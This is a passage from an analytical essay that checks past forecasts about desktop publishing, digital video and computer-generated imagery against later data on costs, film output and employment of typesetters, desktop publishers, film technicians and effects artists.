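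Butler Cox was cautious too. It said managers were right to be wary, because a badly run installation might bring little or no benefit, and it wanted firms to set standards for how documents should look. In 2006, CreativePro's columnist agreed that standards and consistency had been notable problems but considered them essentially solved. The warning was sound for a buyer in 1987 but would have been a poor guide to the next twenty years.

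The Type Directors Club's *The Dawn of Digital Type* quotes a 1985 interview in which Michael Twyman, of the University of Reading, found it hard to imagine computers competing on cost with pencil and paper. He was right that a pencil would stay cheaper than a computer, but designers switched anyway because a pencil sketch still needed a typesetter and a paste-up artist to turn it into a page. Chuck Owen, of the Illinois Institute of Technology, told the same interviewer to expect "a great deal of design done with computer assistance" within five years. His forecast looks right, although he didn't specify how much would count as "a great deal".

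### Did publishers print more, or spend less?

Nobody seems to have known how much was being printed, even when desktop publishing was starting. Butler Cox said American corporations produced more than two trillion pages of information in 1986. Goodstein told The Christian Science Monitor that the United States would produce three trillion pages of technical documentation alone that year. Without a reliable baseline, any estimate of how many extra pages desktop publishing caused would be guesswork.

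Employment in printing and binding gives a rough indication of how much was printed. The two groups of printing press operators listed by Alpert and Auyer together had 199,000 workers in 1988 and 203,000 in 2000. The number of bindery machine operators, who fold and bind the printed sheets, rose from 63,000 to 90,000. Presses presumably became faster over those years, so the same number of operators probably printed more. Printing therefore does not seem to have been shrinking while typesetters lost most of their jobs.

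The total cost of publishing is even harder to trace, because desktop publishing moved costs from one firm's accounts to another's. CreativePro's columnist pointed out that printers used to bill for camera work, paste-up, scans and rounds of proofs, all of which designers later did themselves. So a customer's printing bill could fall while its design bill rose. A statistician who looked only at printers' revenue would see a saving, or a decline in print, even though much of the work had moved to designers. No figures combine printing and design costs, so a prediction that publishing as a whole would become much cheaper can't be scored.

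Some of the saving also went into better work (quality escalation). CreativePro describes designers who produced near-final mock-ups in far less time than they had once spent on marker sketches. Some used the extra time to make more alternatives for the client, who paid no less.

### Jobs that went before 1985

The International Typographical Union, which represented most unionised printers in America, published its membership every two years. White's article reproduces the figures:

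| Year | Members |
|---|---|
| 1962 | 113,703 |
| 1968 | 114,266 |
| 1974 | 101,289 |
| 1978 | 84,938 |
| 1982 | 77,148 |

Union membership fell by 32% between 1968 and 1982, before PageMaker went on sale. (White writes in a caption that it fell by half, which is inconsistent with his own figures.) Membership is an imperfect measure of jobs because it also falls when employers hire non-union staff, and it misses the loss of non-union jobs. The Miami Herald's printers, for example, did not belong to the union, and the number it needed dropped from about 225 to 120 after the 1976 conversion.

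Desktop publishing therefore does not explain the whole decline of typesetting, but the decline did speed up. Union membership shrank by about 2.8% a year from 1968 to 1982, while the two typesetting occupations that BLS tracked shrank by about 7% a year from 1988 to 2000. The two series cover different groups of people, and neither covers 1982 to 1988, when desktop publishing arrived.

One insider's forecast from this period was more accurate than the official one that followed. Johnny Hoover, a manager at the Miami Herald and a former composing-room supervisor, expected the paper to get software that laid out whole pages in two to eight years. He expected the composing room to then need about 35 people instead of 120, a cut of 71%. White's article does not report whether this happened, but the number of typesetting machine operators nationally fell by 66% between 1988 and 2000.

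### Typesetters and designers after 1988

BLS made its projections for 2000 after two decades of falling union membership and four years of desktop publishing. It still expected the number of typesetting machine operators to grow by 14%. The table shows the accuracy of that projection and of those for related occupations, including two from the following decade. The last column shows the error from assuming no change.

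| Occupation | Start | Projected | Actual | Projected ÷ actual | BLS error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *1988 to 2000* | | | | | | |
| Typesetting machine operators | 39,000 | 45,000 | 13,000 | 3.4 | 239% | 197% |
| Precision typesetters | 26,000 | 25,000 | 13,000 | 1.9 | 88% | 98% |
| Artists and commercial artists | 216,000 | 274,000 | 287,000 | 0.95 | 5% | 25% |
| Designers, except interior | 236,000 | 301,000 | 311,000 | 0.97 | 3% | 24% |
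| *2000 to 2010* | | | | | | |
| Desktop publishers | 38,000 | 63,300 | 22,600 | 2.8 | 180% | 68% |
| Graphic designers | 190,000 | 241,000 | 279,200 | 0.86 | 14% | 32% |

BLS did well at forecasting employment for artists and designers, who decided how pages should look. It expected both occupations to grow by 27%, and they grew by 33% and 32% respectively. It did poorly for the workers who carried out those decisions. For typesetting machine operators, a forecast of no change would have been more accurate, and extending the union's decline of 2.8% a year would have been more accurate still. Even that would have predicted about 28,000 operators in 2000, which was roughly 110% too high.

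Alpert and Auyer tested how much of the error came from projected industry sizes and how much from projected staffing patterns, which helps to separate the effect of new ways of working from that of changes in the print business. With the correct industry sizes, the figure for typesetting machine operators would still have been 186% too high, but with the correct staffing patterns the error would have been only 14%. The result for precision typesetters is similar, at 65% and 13%. Publishers and printers stayed in business but employed far fewer typesetters. Desktop publishing may also have caused some of the small error from industry sizes, because typesetting firms that closed when their customers bought Macintoshes would have made the typesetting industry smaller.

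Some typesetters may have kept doing the same work under a new job title. The two typesetting occupations had 65,000 workers in 1988 and 26,000 in 2000, but in 2000 BLS also counted 38,000 desktop publishers under a new set of occupational codes. Together they total 64,000, almost as many as in 1988. That total is an upper limit because the old and new codes may count some of the same people twice. Hecker (2001) warns in *Occupational employment projections to 2010* that occupations under the new codes are not comparable with earlier ones. The loss of typesetting and layout jobs by 2000 could therefore be anywhere from very small to about 60%.

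Artists and designers together gained 146,000 jobs between 1988 and 2000, nearly four times as many as typesetting lost. Many of those jobs did not involve designing pages, because "designers" included people who designed clothes, shop windows and bouquets. Under the new codes, Hecker counts 102,000 floral designers and 190,000 graphic designers in 2000. Cheaper typesetting may have raised the demand for design, but a growing economy would also have raised it.

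### The rise and fall of the desktop publisher

By 2000, desktop publishing looked like a career of its own. BLS projected that the number of desktop publishers would grow 67%, from 38,000 in 2000 to 63,300 in 2010. A copy of its table in Glendale Community College's *Fastest Growing Occupations, 2000-2010 time period* ranks desktop publishers sixth among all occupations for growth, behind five in software and computer support. BLS's *Fastest growing jobs, 2000-2010* (2001) describes eight of the top ten as computer-related, so it must have counted desktop publishers among them.

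Actual employment in 2010 was 22,600, according to the 2012 edition of *Desktop Publishers*, an entry in BLS's careers guide. The occupation had shrunk by 41%, whereas BLS had forecast growth of two thirds. BLS never published an assessment of this forecast. *Evaluation of BLS employment, labor force and macroeconomic projections to 2006, 2008, and 2010* (2015) leaves out occupations because BLS had revised its classification again.

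The recession of 2007–09 explains only a little of the error. BLS had expected total employment to grow by 15% over the decade, but it fell. Without that 15%, the forecast for desktop publishers would still have been 55,000, or 2.4 times the actual number. Employment of graphic designers grew more than forecast despite the same recession. BLS's *Graphic Designers* gives 279,200 for 2010, a rise of 47%, compared with the 27% BLS had projected.

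The early counts were not enough to predict the decline in desktop publishing jobs. BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* gives 34,280 desktop publishers, excluding the self-employed. If the self-employed made up a tenth or more of the occupation, the total had not fallen from the earlier figure of 38,000.

BLS then lowered its forecasts in steps. In *Desktop Publishers*, it expected little or no change in employment from 2006 to 2016. The 2012 edition projected a 15% fall by 2020, to 19,200, and BLS later projected a 16% fall from 2018 to 2028. The August 2026 edition puts employment at 4,600 in 2025, 80% below 2010 and 88% below 2000. Employment had been falling by about 10% a year, which would amount to roughly 65% over a decade, but BLS now projects a fall of 14% by 2035, to 4,000.

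BLS gives two main reasons for the decline, which have different implications for forecasting a tool's effects. First, graphic designers, web designers and editors took over the work. More powerful computers and cheaper software made it easy for people outside the printing trade to lay out their own pages, so fewer employers needed a specialist. Second, organisations moved from print to the internet. The 2012 edition also mentions the automation of simple layouts and the possibility of sending work abroad.

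The number of specialists depends on all of these at once:

desktop publishers = pages to lay out × hours per page × specialists' share of those hours ÷ hours each specialist works in a year

The decline of print reduces the number of pages, automation reduces the hours each page takes, and specialists' share of the work shrinks as designers and editors take it over. Employment figures measure only the combined effect, and modest changes in each factor can produce a large one. The number of desktop publishers fell by 41% between 2000 and 2010. If working hours were unchanged, a 16% fall in each of the three factors would be enough to produce that drop. Producing the full decline from 2000 to 2025 would take a fall of about half in each.

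There are no data on pages or hours that would show how much each cause contributed. If the decline of print were the only cause, the number of pages needing layout would have had to fall by 41% by 2010 and 88% by 2025. The number of graphic designers grew up to 2010, which makes so large a fall less likely, although many of them were working on websites by then. Employers had already cut one group of layout specialists, typesetters, in the 1990s without printing any less.

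People in other jobs could also take over the work easily. BLS says that a new desktop publisher needs about a month of training on the job, and a graphic designer already has the software and knows what the page should look like. Handing the layout to a second person takes time and can introduce mistakes. As the tools became easier to use, people in other jobs could do the layout themselves, so the number of desktop publishers fell even as desktop publishing grew. BLS seems to have assumed in 2001 that both would grow.

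The median pay of the few remaining specialists was 8% above the median for all workers in 2025, the same as in 2010. This may be because employers kept the most experienced people, or the ones with the hardest work. A forecaster who looked only at wages would have missed the loss of four fifths of the jobs.

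## Digital video

Desktop publishing replaced most of the steps in making a master page. Digital video replaced steps that accounted for only a small part of a studio's spending on a film. Those steps had been expensive enough to keep most amateurs from making a film at all, so the change mattered much more to amateurs than to studios.

In 1990 editors still cut and joined film by hand, and laboratories made the copies, called prints, that studios shipped to cinemas. Much of the editing moved to computers during the 1990s, digital cameras began to displace film cameras after 2000, and most cinemas switched to digital projectors between about 2009 and 2013.

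### Claims about price, output and jobs

Coppola made his prediction about the girl in Ohio in the 1991 documentary *Hearts of Darkness*. The longer version in Far Out's *Francis Ford Coppola shares his hopes for the future of cinema* begins with "little 8mm video recorders" and the hope that people "who normally wouldn't make movies are going to be making them". The prediction is about output and has no date, so the ten-year rule sets its deadline at 2001.

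Lucas's prediction that production costs would fall by up to 90% by 2003 is still the boldest claim about price. By March 1999 he was also promoting digital projection. Deseret News' *Coming soon movies shown on digital projectors* reports that he told cinema owners at ShoWest, their annual convention, about "savings in cost", without saying how large. The newspaper pointed out that the studios would get the savings, and that nobody was saying what would happen to ticket prices.

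Trade forecasters in those years mostly predicted how soon cinemas would buy digital projectors. These forecasts fit none of the three headings, but they matter for price because studios have to keep paying for prints until cinemas can show films without them.

### What became cheaper

*Cinematic Explosion* (Waldfogel, 2015) puts the price of a professional film camera before 2000 at about $250,000. By 2008, a film-maker could buy a camera that shot professional-quality high-definition video for $2,000. KQED's *At the Movies, No More Film* cites 2012 figures of about $1,500 to make and ship one film print, compared with $150 for a digital copy. The table also includes the average cost of a studio film and Lucas's comparison of film stock with videotape.

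| | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, to buy | $250,000 before 2000 | $2,000 by 2008 | −99% |
| Film stock and processing, or tape, for *Episode II* | $2.5 million on film | $15,000 on tape | −99% |
| One copy for a cinema | $1,500 on film | $150 as a file | −90% |
| Average studio film, production only | $29.9 million in 1993 | $63.9 million in 2003 | +114% |

The fall in camera prices mattered less to studios than to amateurs, because studios usually rented their cameras. The two cameras in the table were also different products, so the 99% figure is based on list prices and isn't adjusted for quality.

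Editing suites are harder to price. Soloveichik (2013), in *Theatrical Movies As Capital Assets*, a study for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, had no price index for editing equipment and used the general index for computers instead. She estimated that computers rose from a negligible part of film budgets in 1990 to 15% of a live-action film's budget by 2000, including effects work as well as editing. The share then stayed level while computers became much cheaper, which means that studios were escalating quality by buying far more computing for each film.

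### Why studio films did not become cheaper

The averages in the last row of the table come from the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), the trade group of the major studios, which published them until the late 2000s. The Los Angeles Times (1995) gives $29.9 million for 1993 and $34.3 million for 1994. Screen Daily gives $47.7 million for 2001 and $58.8 million for 2002, and reports a further 8.6% increase for 2003.

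If Lucas had been right about films of this kind, their average cost would have fallen to about $3 million by 2003. It was actually 21 times that. Consumer prices rose by about 27% over the decade, so inflation explains only a small part of the increase. Films would probably have cost even more without digital tools, but for the saving to have been 90%, the average film of 2003 would have had to cost $639 million by the old methods. The prediction got the direction of change wrong for feature films, though Lucas might have objected to this test because his evidence came from a television series.

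Film costs were already rising before computers had much of a role in filmmaking. *Feature film negative costs* (Fisher, 2001) puts the increase during the 1980s at around 250%, based on MPAA data.

The later MPAA figures understate film costs because they count only what the association's members spent, and from 2004 hedge funds and other outside investors were paying for a growing part of many films. CinemaTech's *The MPAA's Annual Report, Video on the Xbox, and More* (2007) gives an average cost of $65.8 million for 2006, only about 3% above 2003. Because outside money is missing from that average, the small increase doesn't show that digital cameras, which were spreading in those years, were controlling costs. Los Angeles Times' *Movie ticket sales hit record* quotes Roger Smith, an analyst at Global Media Intelligence, who said costs were "going through the roof" while the official average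 stayed flat. For 2007 the MPAA reported an average of $70.8 million, while Smith's firm put it at $81.6 million with the outside money included.

The cost-share formula explains most of the gap between cheap equipment and expensive films. In 2003 the average MPAA film cost a little over $100 million to make and market. Suppose it spent $2.5 million on film stock and processing, which was Lucas's estimate for *Episode II* and is generous for an average film. LAist reports that the major studios spent more than $631 million on prints for North America that year, or about $3.2 million for each of the 198 films in the MPAA's figures. Film stock, processing and prints together would then be just under 6% of the total. Eliminating film stock and processing and cutting the cost of prints by 90% would have saved about $5.4 million, or 5%, which is only slightly more than the $5.1 million by which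 the average production cost rose that year.

Free computers would have removed at most another 15% of the production budget, and faster shooting and editing would have saved some wages. But about a third of the total went on advertising and prints, and cheaper cameras would not have lowered the price of a television commercial. Cheaper production would have affected ticket prices even less. Soloveichik estimates that the cost of the film itself accounts for about 25% of the price of a cinema ticket. If every film had cost half as much to make, and cinemas had passed on the whole saving, the average ticket price in 2007 would have fallen from $6.88 to about $6.02.

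For a film with almost no budget, the same budget items make up most of the cost. Waldfogel gives the example of Ed Burns, who made *Newlyweds* in 2011 for $9,000 with a Canon stills camera and three lenses. An old-style film camera would have cost nearly 28 times the whole budget, and one print to show a distributor would have cost a sixth of the budget. Brad Anderson, who shot the thriller *Session 9* on digital video, told Time that the cost of a single print "can kill your budget". Equipment is also such a large share of the cost because a $9,000 budget can't cover normal wages for the cast and crew. So filmmakers could save the 90% that Lucas promised, and perhaps more, but only if they weren't paying for the things that make up most of a studio's budget.

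### The price of an unchanged film

Average film budgets depend on both the price of each input and how much of it film-makers use, and Soloveichik tried to separate the two. She took the 100 US films with the largest crews in each year from 2000 to 2009 and estimated how their budgets varied with the size of the cast and crew, the number of locations and the number of effects companies. For live-action films, each extra crew member was associated with a budget $172,000 higher, and each extra location with one $1.1 million higher. To calculate a price index, she divided the budgets studios reported in a given year by the budgets these estimates predicted. The index doubles if studios report spending twice as much for the same inputs.

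Between 2000 and 2009 the index was almost flat, while the price of services overall rose by 32%. A film with the same cast, crew, locations and effects companies therefore became about 24% cheaper relative to other services. Soloveichik credits digital cameras and computers for this, which is plausible, but her method can't rule out other causes, such as studios filming in countries with lower wages. The index is also volatile, sometimes falling by a quarter in one year and recovering in the next. Missing data are a smaller problem for this decade than for earlier ones, because 81% of major films have a reported budget, compared with 22% before 1990.

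The best evidence that digital methods reduced the product cost of a studio film is a relative saving of about a quarter over nine years. Studios spent more than they saved on making films larger. They paid much of that money to effects companies, whose work is part of the history of computer-generated imagery.

### Waiting for the projectors

By 1999 digital projection worked well enough to convince the people who would have to buy it. Ken Higgins, a vice president of the Cinemark chain, saw it demonstrated at ShoWest and said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Is that all folks?* that it was "only about three to five years away". The consultancy SRI expected the industry to spend $3 billion converting 21,000 theatres by 2005, according to Widescreen Review's *Entertainment Industry To Spend $3 Billion By 2005 To Convert 21,000 Theatres* (2000). That comes to $143,000 per theatre, about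 the price of one projector, so SRI presumably meant screens rather than buildings. 4RFV's *Electronic Cinema Predicted to Transform Film Industry* (2000) reports two forecasts by the media analysts Screen Digest, one for 2005 and one for the following twenty years.

*$8 billion Digital Cinema Market Beckons*, a press release from Dodona Research in late 2007, gives the first dependable count of digital cinema screens. By September 2007, cinemas worldwide had converted 4,627 screens, not quite 5% of the total. The UCLA Film & Television Archive quotes a later figure, apparently for early 2013, of 94,638 out of nearly 130,000.

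| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cinemark: digital in three to five years | 1999 | Under 5% of screens in 2007 |
| SRI: 21,000 conversions by 2005 | 2000 | 4,627 in 2007 |
| Screen Digest: 10,000 screens by 2005 | 2000 | 4,627 in 2007 |
| Screen Digest: complete change within twenty years | 2000 | 73% after about thirteen years |
| Dodona Research: perhaps half of all screens by 2013 | 2007 | 73% |

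SRI's forecast was at least four and a half times the actual number, even allowing two extra years. Screen Digest's forecast for 2005 was more than twice the actual number, but its twenty-year forecast was sound and, if anything, cautious. Dodona's forecast, made once conversion was under way, was too low. In May 2013 the film scholar David Bordwell wrote that theaters had almost stopped showing new releases on 35mm film.

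Lucas tried to speed up the switch to digital projection. *You ought to be in pixels*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports his announcement that cinemas without digital projectors by 2005 would not be able to show the third *Star Wars* prequel. So few cinemas had digital projectors that carrying out the threat would have kept the film out of nearly every cinema in the world, and it was released on film prints as well as digitally.

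The delay arose mainly because cinemas would have to buy the projectors while studios would collect the savings on prints. Picture quality had little to do with it. A digital projector cost $100,000 to $150,000, the Las Vegas Sun reported in 2004, against $30,000 for a good film projector. *Coming Attractions*, an article in the Directors Guild of America's magazine, puts the cost of converting all 36,000 American screens at $3.6 billion and describes nearly four years of squabbling before the two sides reached a deal in the summer of 2005. If the studios had paid all of it and each year saved 90% of what they spent on North American prints in 2003, they would have recovered the money in a little over six years. Conversion took off only when outside firms offered to finance it.

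John Fithian, head of the cinema owners' association, gave the best-known estimates of those savings. In 2000 he put them at about $800 million, according to DVD Review's *Experts say the dawn of digital cinema is still some years away*, and by 2004 at up to $1 billion a year. Both figures exceed the $631 million that the major studios were spending on North American prints, so they could be right only if they included foreign prints or smaller distributors. Fithian was arguing that studios should pay for the projectors, which gave him a reason to make the savings look large. He was more accurate about the saving on each copy than Lucas had been about whole films, since a copy did become about 90% cheaper.

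### Waldfogel's count of new films

Coppola's forecast about output was much more accurate than any forecast about price. Waldfogel tested whether cheaper production and distribution had brought more films to market, and whether audiences wanted them. He compiled a list of 81,032 American features and documentaries from 1980 to 2013 from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), and classed a film as independent if none of eight major studios had produced it. He matched the list to box-office takings, DVD charts, television schedules, the catalogues of online services, and reviews.

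Annual film production grew from a few hundred in 1980 to about 2,000 just before 2000, and to nearly 7,000 in 2012. MPAA members released between about 150 and 250 films a year throughout, so almost all of the growth happened outside the big studios. The mix of films changed in a way that is consistent with falling costs. Action films, which are expensive, fell from a quarter of all films to 11%, and dramas rose from 18% to 30%. The mix hardly changed among the 200 most popular films of each year.

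Waldfogel used submissions to the Sundance Film Festival to check whether IMDb had just become better at listing obscure films. Submissions rose from 1,285 in 2004 to 2,021 in 2008, an increase of 57%. Film-makers had to pay a fee to submit, so these were probably real films by people who hoped to show them. The festival could have become more attractive in those years, but that would have to explain a large increase in a short time.

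The number of films was already growing quickly before digital cameras arrived. If "a few hundred" in 1980 means 300 to 500, output grew by 8 to 10% a year up to 2000. It then grew by about 10% a year until 2012. The explosion is much less dramatic in percentages than in numbers of films, and some of it may have continued a trend that began with video cassettes and cable television. By 1985, cinemas supplied only a quarter of Hollywood's revenue. Soloveichik estimates that in 2007 studios earned $14.4 billion from American cable channels and $6.4 billion from cinemas. With so many channels to fill, film-makers had reasons to make more films even without a fall in production costs.

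Cheap cameras also arrived at about the same time as online shops and streaming services, which could distribute films that cinemas turned down. Waldfogel groups these changes together as digitisation. His data can't show how many of the extra films would have been made with only the cameras or only the online outlets.

These counts leave out YouTube, which opened in 2005. Soloveichik excludes films distributed there because they differ so much from cinema films. Waldfogel counts features and documentaries, and most of what amateurs shoot with a parent's camera is neither. Including uploads would make the growth in output look enormous, but a one-minute clip isn't equivalent to a feature film, and any formula for converting one into the other would be disputed.

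### Whether the extra films found audiences

Waldfogel expected some of the films made only because costs had fallen to be good, because investors cannot reliably predict which films will succeed. Perhaps one project in ten earns back its cost, and nobody knows beforehand which one it will be. Investors expected these additional films to earn little, but with success so hard to predict, making more films produces more surprises, including good ones. He extends the argument to other media in *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age of Music, Movies, Books*.

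Independent films took about 20% of American box-office revenue from the late 1990s until 2005, and more than 40% in 2012. Their share of the weekly lists of bestselling or most-rented DVDs rose from 20% in 2000 to 50% in 2012. They made up a quarter of the films from 1980 that television channels were still showing, and two thirds of those from 2006 to 2009.

These shares overstate the success of cheap films, because "independent" here describes the producer and not the budget. *The Hunger Games*, one of the biggest hits of 2012, came from Lionsgate, which is not among Waldfogel's eight majors, and it cost far more than an amateur could spend. The television figures also partly reflect the price of rights, since a channel may show an independent film because it was cheap to license. Waldfogel makes this point about Netflix, whose catalogue at the time avoided recent expensive studio films.

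He also looked for signs that films had got better. The number scoring 87 or higher on Rotten Tomatoes, a site that combines critics' reviews, rose from about 35 a year in the mid-1990s to about 80 a year after 2003. Part of that increase may come from critics reviewing more films. Among films ranked roughly 800th to 1,000th in popularity, the proportion with any review rose from zero in the early 1990s to about 60% after 2005. His other measure, which doesn't rely on critics, was how often films from each year appeared on television, adjusted for channels showing old films less often. By this measure, films from 2000 appeared about 170% more than films from 1990. The measure fell for films made after 2006, when the number of new films was rising fastest, but stayed above its level before the mid-1990s.

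Most of the added films reached few people. Of the roughly 6,000 films Americans made in 2010, cinemas showed 534. Amazon, which accepted almost anything, was selling only 1,230 of them, or about one in five, in late 2013. As the supply of films grew, cinema ticket sales in the United States and Canada fell from 1.64 billion in 2002 to about 1.4 billion in 2007.

Coppola was right about the direction of change. Large numbers of people who would not normally have made films did make them, but production did not accelerate until about 2003, and the $2,000 camera arrived seven years after his deadline. No database can show how many of these people were Mozarts.

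### More technicians, more directors

Coppola's other claim, that the professionalism of film-making would be destroyed, fails if it means jobs. Between 1988 and 2000 the number of actors, directors and producers in the United States almost doubled. The official forecasters had been too pessimistic as well, and for technicians they got the direction wrong. These are the two relevant rows from Alpert and Auyer:

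| | Broadcast and sound technicians | Actors, directors and producers |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in 1988 | 27,000 | 80,000 |
| Projected for 2000 | 19,000 (−31%) | 104,000 (+30%) |
| Actual in 2000 | 39,000 (+42%) | 158,000 (+97%) |
| Absolute percent error | 51% | 34% |
| Error with correct industry sizes | 52% | 31% |
| Error with correct staffing patterns | 6% | 18% |

A forecast of no change would have been about 30% too low for technicians, which is more accurate than the BLS projection. For actors, directors and producers, it would have been 49% too low, and the BLS projection was more accurate.

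BLS's forecast for technicians would have been no more accurate if it had known how large each industry would become, so the growth of cable television does not easily explain the extra technician jobs. Industries employed about twice as many technicians as BLS expected for their size. It looks as though BLS expected new equipment to replace technicians, but stations hired more of them to run it. Cable could still explain some of the extra jobs if technicians made up a larger share of the workforce at cable companies than at ordinary broadcasters and BLS had put the two in one industry. For actors, directors and producers, a good part of the error came from unexpected growth in their industries, which is consistent with an expansion of cable and home video.

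The period ends just as digital cameras were appearing, so these rows reflect computer editing and the growth of television but almost none of the effect of cheap cameras. The review also has no separate row for film editors or camera operators, whose jobs the new tools affected most directly. The two rows can't simply be extended to the present because the occupational codes changed.

Census data on the industry extend a little later and seem to show a different pattern. Soloveichik reports that employment in film, theatre and some of television rose by only 10% between 1980 and 2008, while her measure of film output rose by more than 400%. These figures don't show that technology cut the labour in each unit of output by nearly 80%, because she builds her measure of output largely from counts of cast, crew, locations and effects companies. If ten people with better tools replaced twenty,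 the measure would record less output, rather than the same output from fewer workers.

She attributes the gap mainly to American studios moving much of their production abroad and giving more work to contractors whom the Census doesn't count as film workers. By September 2000, members of Congress had asked the U.S. Department of Commerce to report on how the move abroad was affecting drivers, grips, costumers and other crew. A forecaster could have blamed digital tools for the loss of Los Angeles crew jobs that had moved to another country.

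Evidence on earnings is thin. A Netflix-funded study by Davies and colleagues states that both wages and employment in film rose as the industry came to rely on new technology. That statement doesn't distinguish editors from effects artists, or the effect of the tools from that of streaming services competing for staff. It also doesn't cover the people who made the thousands of films that never reached a cinema or an online shop. Many of them probably worked for little or nothing, and average wages exclude anyone who wasn't paid.

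## Computer-generated imagery and animation

Cameras and film stock were a small part of a studio's budget, so even free ones could not have made its films much cheaper. Effects and animation are a more favourable test of the old predictions, because an animated film consists almost entirely of work that computers were supposed to make cheaper.

### Costs that disappeared and costs that replaced them

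Before the 1990s, an effects crew that needed a spaceship built and filmed a miniature. Matte painters painted the parts of a scene that nobody could afford to build, and technicians combined the pieces by rephotographing the film. In hand-drawn animation, most of the money went to drawings. Davies and colleagues report that a 20-minute episode of Japanese animation takes 3,000 to 4,000 drawings. At 24 frames a second, the episode has 28,800 frames, so each drawing covers seven to ten frames on average.

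CGI removed most of these costs but added the cost of fast machines, software and programmers. One digital creature can consist of hundreds or thousands of separate files made by different people, and studios hire technical directors to write the code that connects them. They often rebuild part of that system for the next film.

Much of this spending comes before the first finished shot. Suppose a digital dinosaur costs $500,000 to build and $20,000 for each shot it appears in, while a mechanical one costs $60,000 a shot. The digital dinosaur has a lower total cost only if it appears in at least thirteen shots. By the hundredth shot, its average cost has fallen to $25,000, which gives the director good reason to ask for more shots.

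### Predictions about effects, model makers and actors

George Lucas's forecast of savings of up to 90% failed for whole films, but it also covered effects, and Davies and colleagues offer some support for that part. They say *District 9* (2009) achieved CGI of similar quality to that of the very expensive *The Lord of the Rings* trilogy (2001–2003) at a fraction of the cost. They don't give the effects budget of either production, so the size of the fall can't be checked against Lucas's figure. At least part of the fall also came after 2003, the deadline under the ten-year rule.

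Phil Tippett's remark about becoming extinct was wrong about Tippett himself. *Phil Tippett Didn't Go Extinct and Neither Will You* (2025) describes the device that kept his team employed on *Jurassic Park*, a jointed metal skeleton like those inside stop-motion puppets, with a sensor on each joint. The animators posed it frame by frame, as they had posed puppets, and the sensors sent each pose to a computer. The production still needed their knowledge of how an animal should move, even though it no longer needed their puppets.

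Artists who drew by hand were at greater risk. Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former head of DreamWorks Animation, wrote in September 2026 about the artists who lost their work when the studio stopped making hand-drawn features, according to *Katzenberg On AI In Animation, Artist Jobs, And Compensation* (Lang, 2026).

The idea that computers would replace actors became popular around 2001, when *Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within* was released with an entirely computer-generated cast. These predictions were seldom specific enough to score for accuracy. For the next two decades, film-makers mostly based digital characters on actors' performances. Gollum in *The Lord of the Rings*, for example, was created with motion capture, which records a performer's movements and transfers them to a computer model.

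### Faster machines and slower frames

*Toy Story* (1995), the first feature-length computer-animated film, reportedly took Pixar about 800,000 machine-hours for roughly 114,000 frames, or about seven hours per frame. Pixar's *Monsters University* (2013) reportedly took 29 hours per frame. These figures are rough because they come from interviews and press reports.

Those hours aren't strictly comparable, because the first figure is for whole workstations and the second is for single processor cores. But if a core in 2013 was even 100 times as fast as a 1995 workstation, it could have rendered an average *Toy Story* frame in about four minutes. Frames in the later film instead took four times as long as *Toy Story*'s and, on that assumption, about 400 times as much computation. In an unusually pure case of quality escalation, Pixar used the faster machines for fur, softer light and crowds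 of characters.

Budgets also rose. *Toy Story* reportedly cost about $30 million and *Toy Story 3* (2010) about $200 million, more than four times as much after adjusting for inflation. Part of the difference reflects the low costs of a young studio making its first feature.

Live-action films followed a similar path. The budget of *Jurassic Park* is usually given as $63 million, or about $107 million in 2017 prices. A list by The Numbers, *"Visual Effects, Animation/Live Action (Production Method)" Movies*, reports budgets of $200 million for both *Rogue One* (2016) and the second *Guardians of the Galaxy* (2017). The number of effects shots rose much faster than the budgets. *Jurassic Park* had only a few dozen shots with computer-generated dinosaurs. *Dune: Part Two* had 2,147 effects shots, according to Webb's *Oscar Preview* (2025), and the third *Guardians* film had more than 3,000,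 according to the trade magazine VFX Voice. Recent counts include small repairs, such as painting out a wire, so they overstate the increase. Still, if 60 shots became 3,000 and each one cost 90% less, the total cost would be five times as large.

Some of the saving went into revisions, which shot counts don't include. *The Limits of Disruption* (Narayan, Nairn and colleagues) cites research on machine-learning denoisers, which clean up a grainy, half-finished image so that the computer can stop calculating sooner. Studios that used them cut rendering times, and artists used the time to try more versions.

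A prediction that a given image would become cheaper to produce was therefore right, probably by a very wide margin, but the same prediction about leading animated or effects-heavy films was wrong, because they became more expensive.

### What film credits show about jobs

No statistical agency has kept a long-run count of effects artists, so researchers count names in film credits. Davies and colleagues use a count by Jordan Gowanlock, who studies the effects industry. It covers technical credits in the 15 highest-budget live-action films of each year from 1990 to 2016. Visual-effects credits rose dramatically in every category up to 2010. The most common role became compositing, which means combining separate elements into one image. Davies and colleagues conclude that CGI created an employment boom. (The title of the post they cite refers to "IMDb's top 250 movies", which is a different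 sample, so it isn't certain which films the count covers.)

In *Which film jobs are increasing and which are decreasing?*, the film-industry analyst Stephen Follows found the same pattern in a much larger sample of 7,905 films released in North American cinemas between 2000 and 2018. The average film in 2018 credited four times as many visual-effects workers as the average film in 2000. Jobs in optical effects, physical colour adjustment and film-negative handling declined most steeply. Follows thinks most of the digital work created new effects and only some of it replaced physical ones. If so, the new jobs came mainly from film-makers asking for images that nobody had paid for before.

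Gowanlock's sample probably exaggerates the trend for the industry as a whole, because expensive films use the most effects. Follows found in *Which are the largest departments on a movie set* that half of 8,095 films credited fewer than 168 people, while the largest 92 films accounted for a tenth of all credits. A boom confined to a few dozen blockbusters would look much larger in a count of the top 15 films than in a broader sample.

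Credits also leave out some effects workers. Follows explains in *How has the average Hollywood movie crew changed?* that a studio often splits a film's effects among several companies and limits how many names each may submit. Credits would rise without any hiring if studios relaxed those limits over time, and would understate the growth if studios tightened them.

A credit is also not the same as a job. One artist who works on five films in a year adds five credits to the total, the same number as five artists who work on one film each. The USC Annenberg Inclusion Initiative's *Invisible in Visual Effects* (2021) counted 103,972 effects credits in 400 popular films from 2016 to 2019, or about 260 a film, but that total doesn't measure how many people earned a living from the work. Credits don't record hours or pay either, and a model maker who left the industry stops appearing in them.

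Broader statistics are consistent with growth but can't confirm it. Davies and colleagues show that American employment in film and sound recording rose strongly in the 1990s, stayed level in the 2000s and rose again in the 2010s. That series also includes people who work in cinemas and recording studios, so it could rise even if effects artists were losing work.

### Why the effects companies did not get rich

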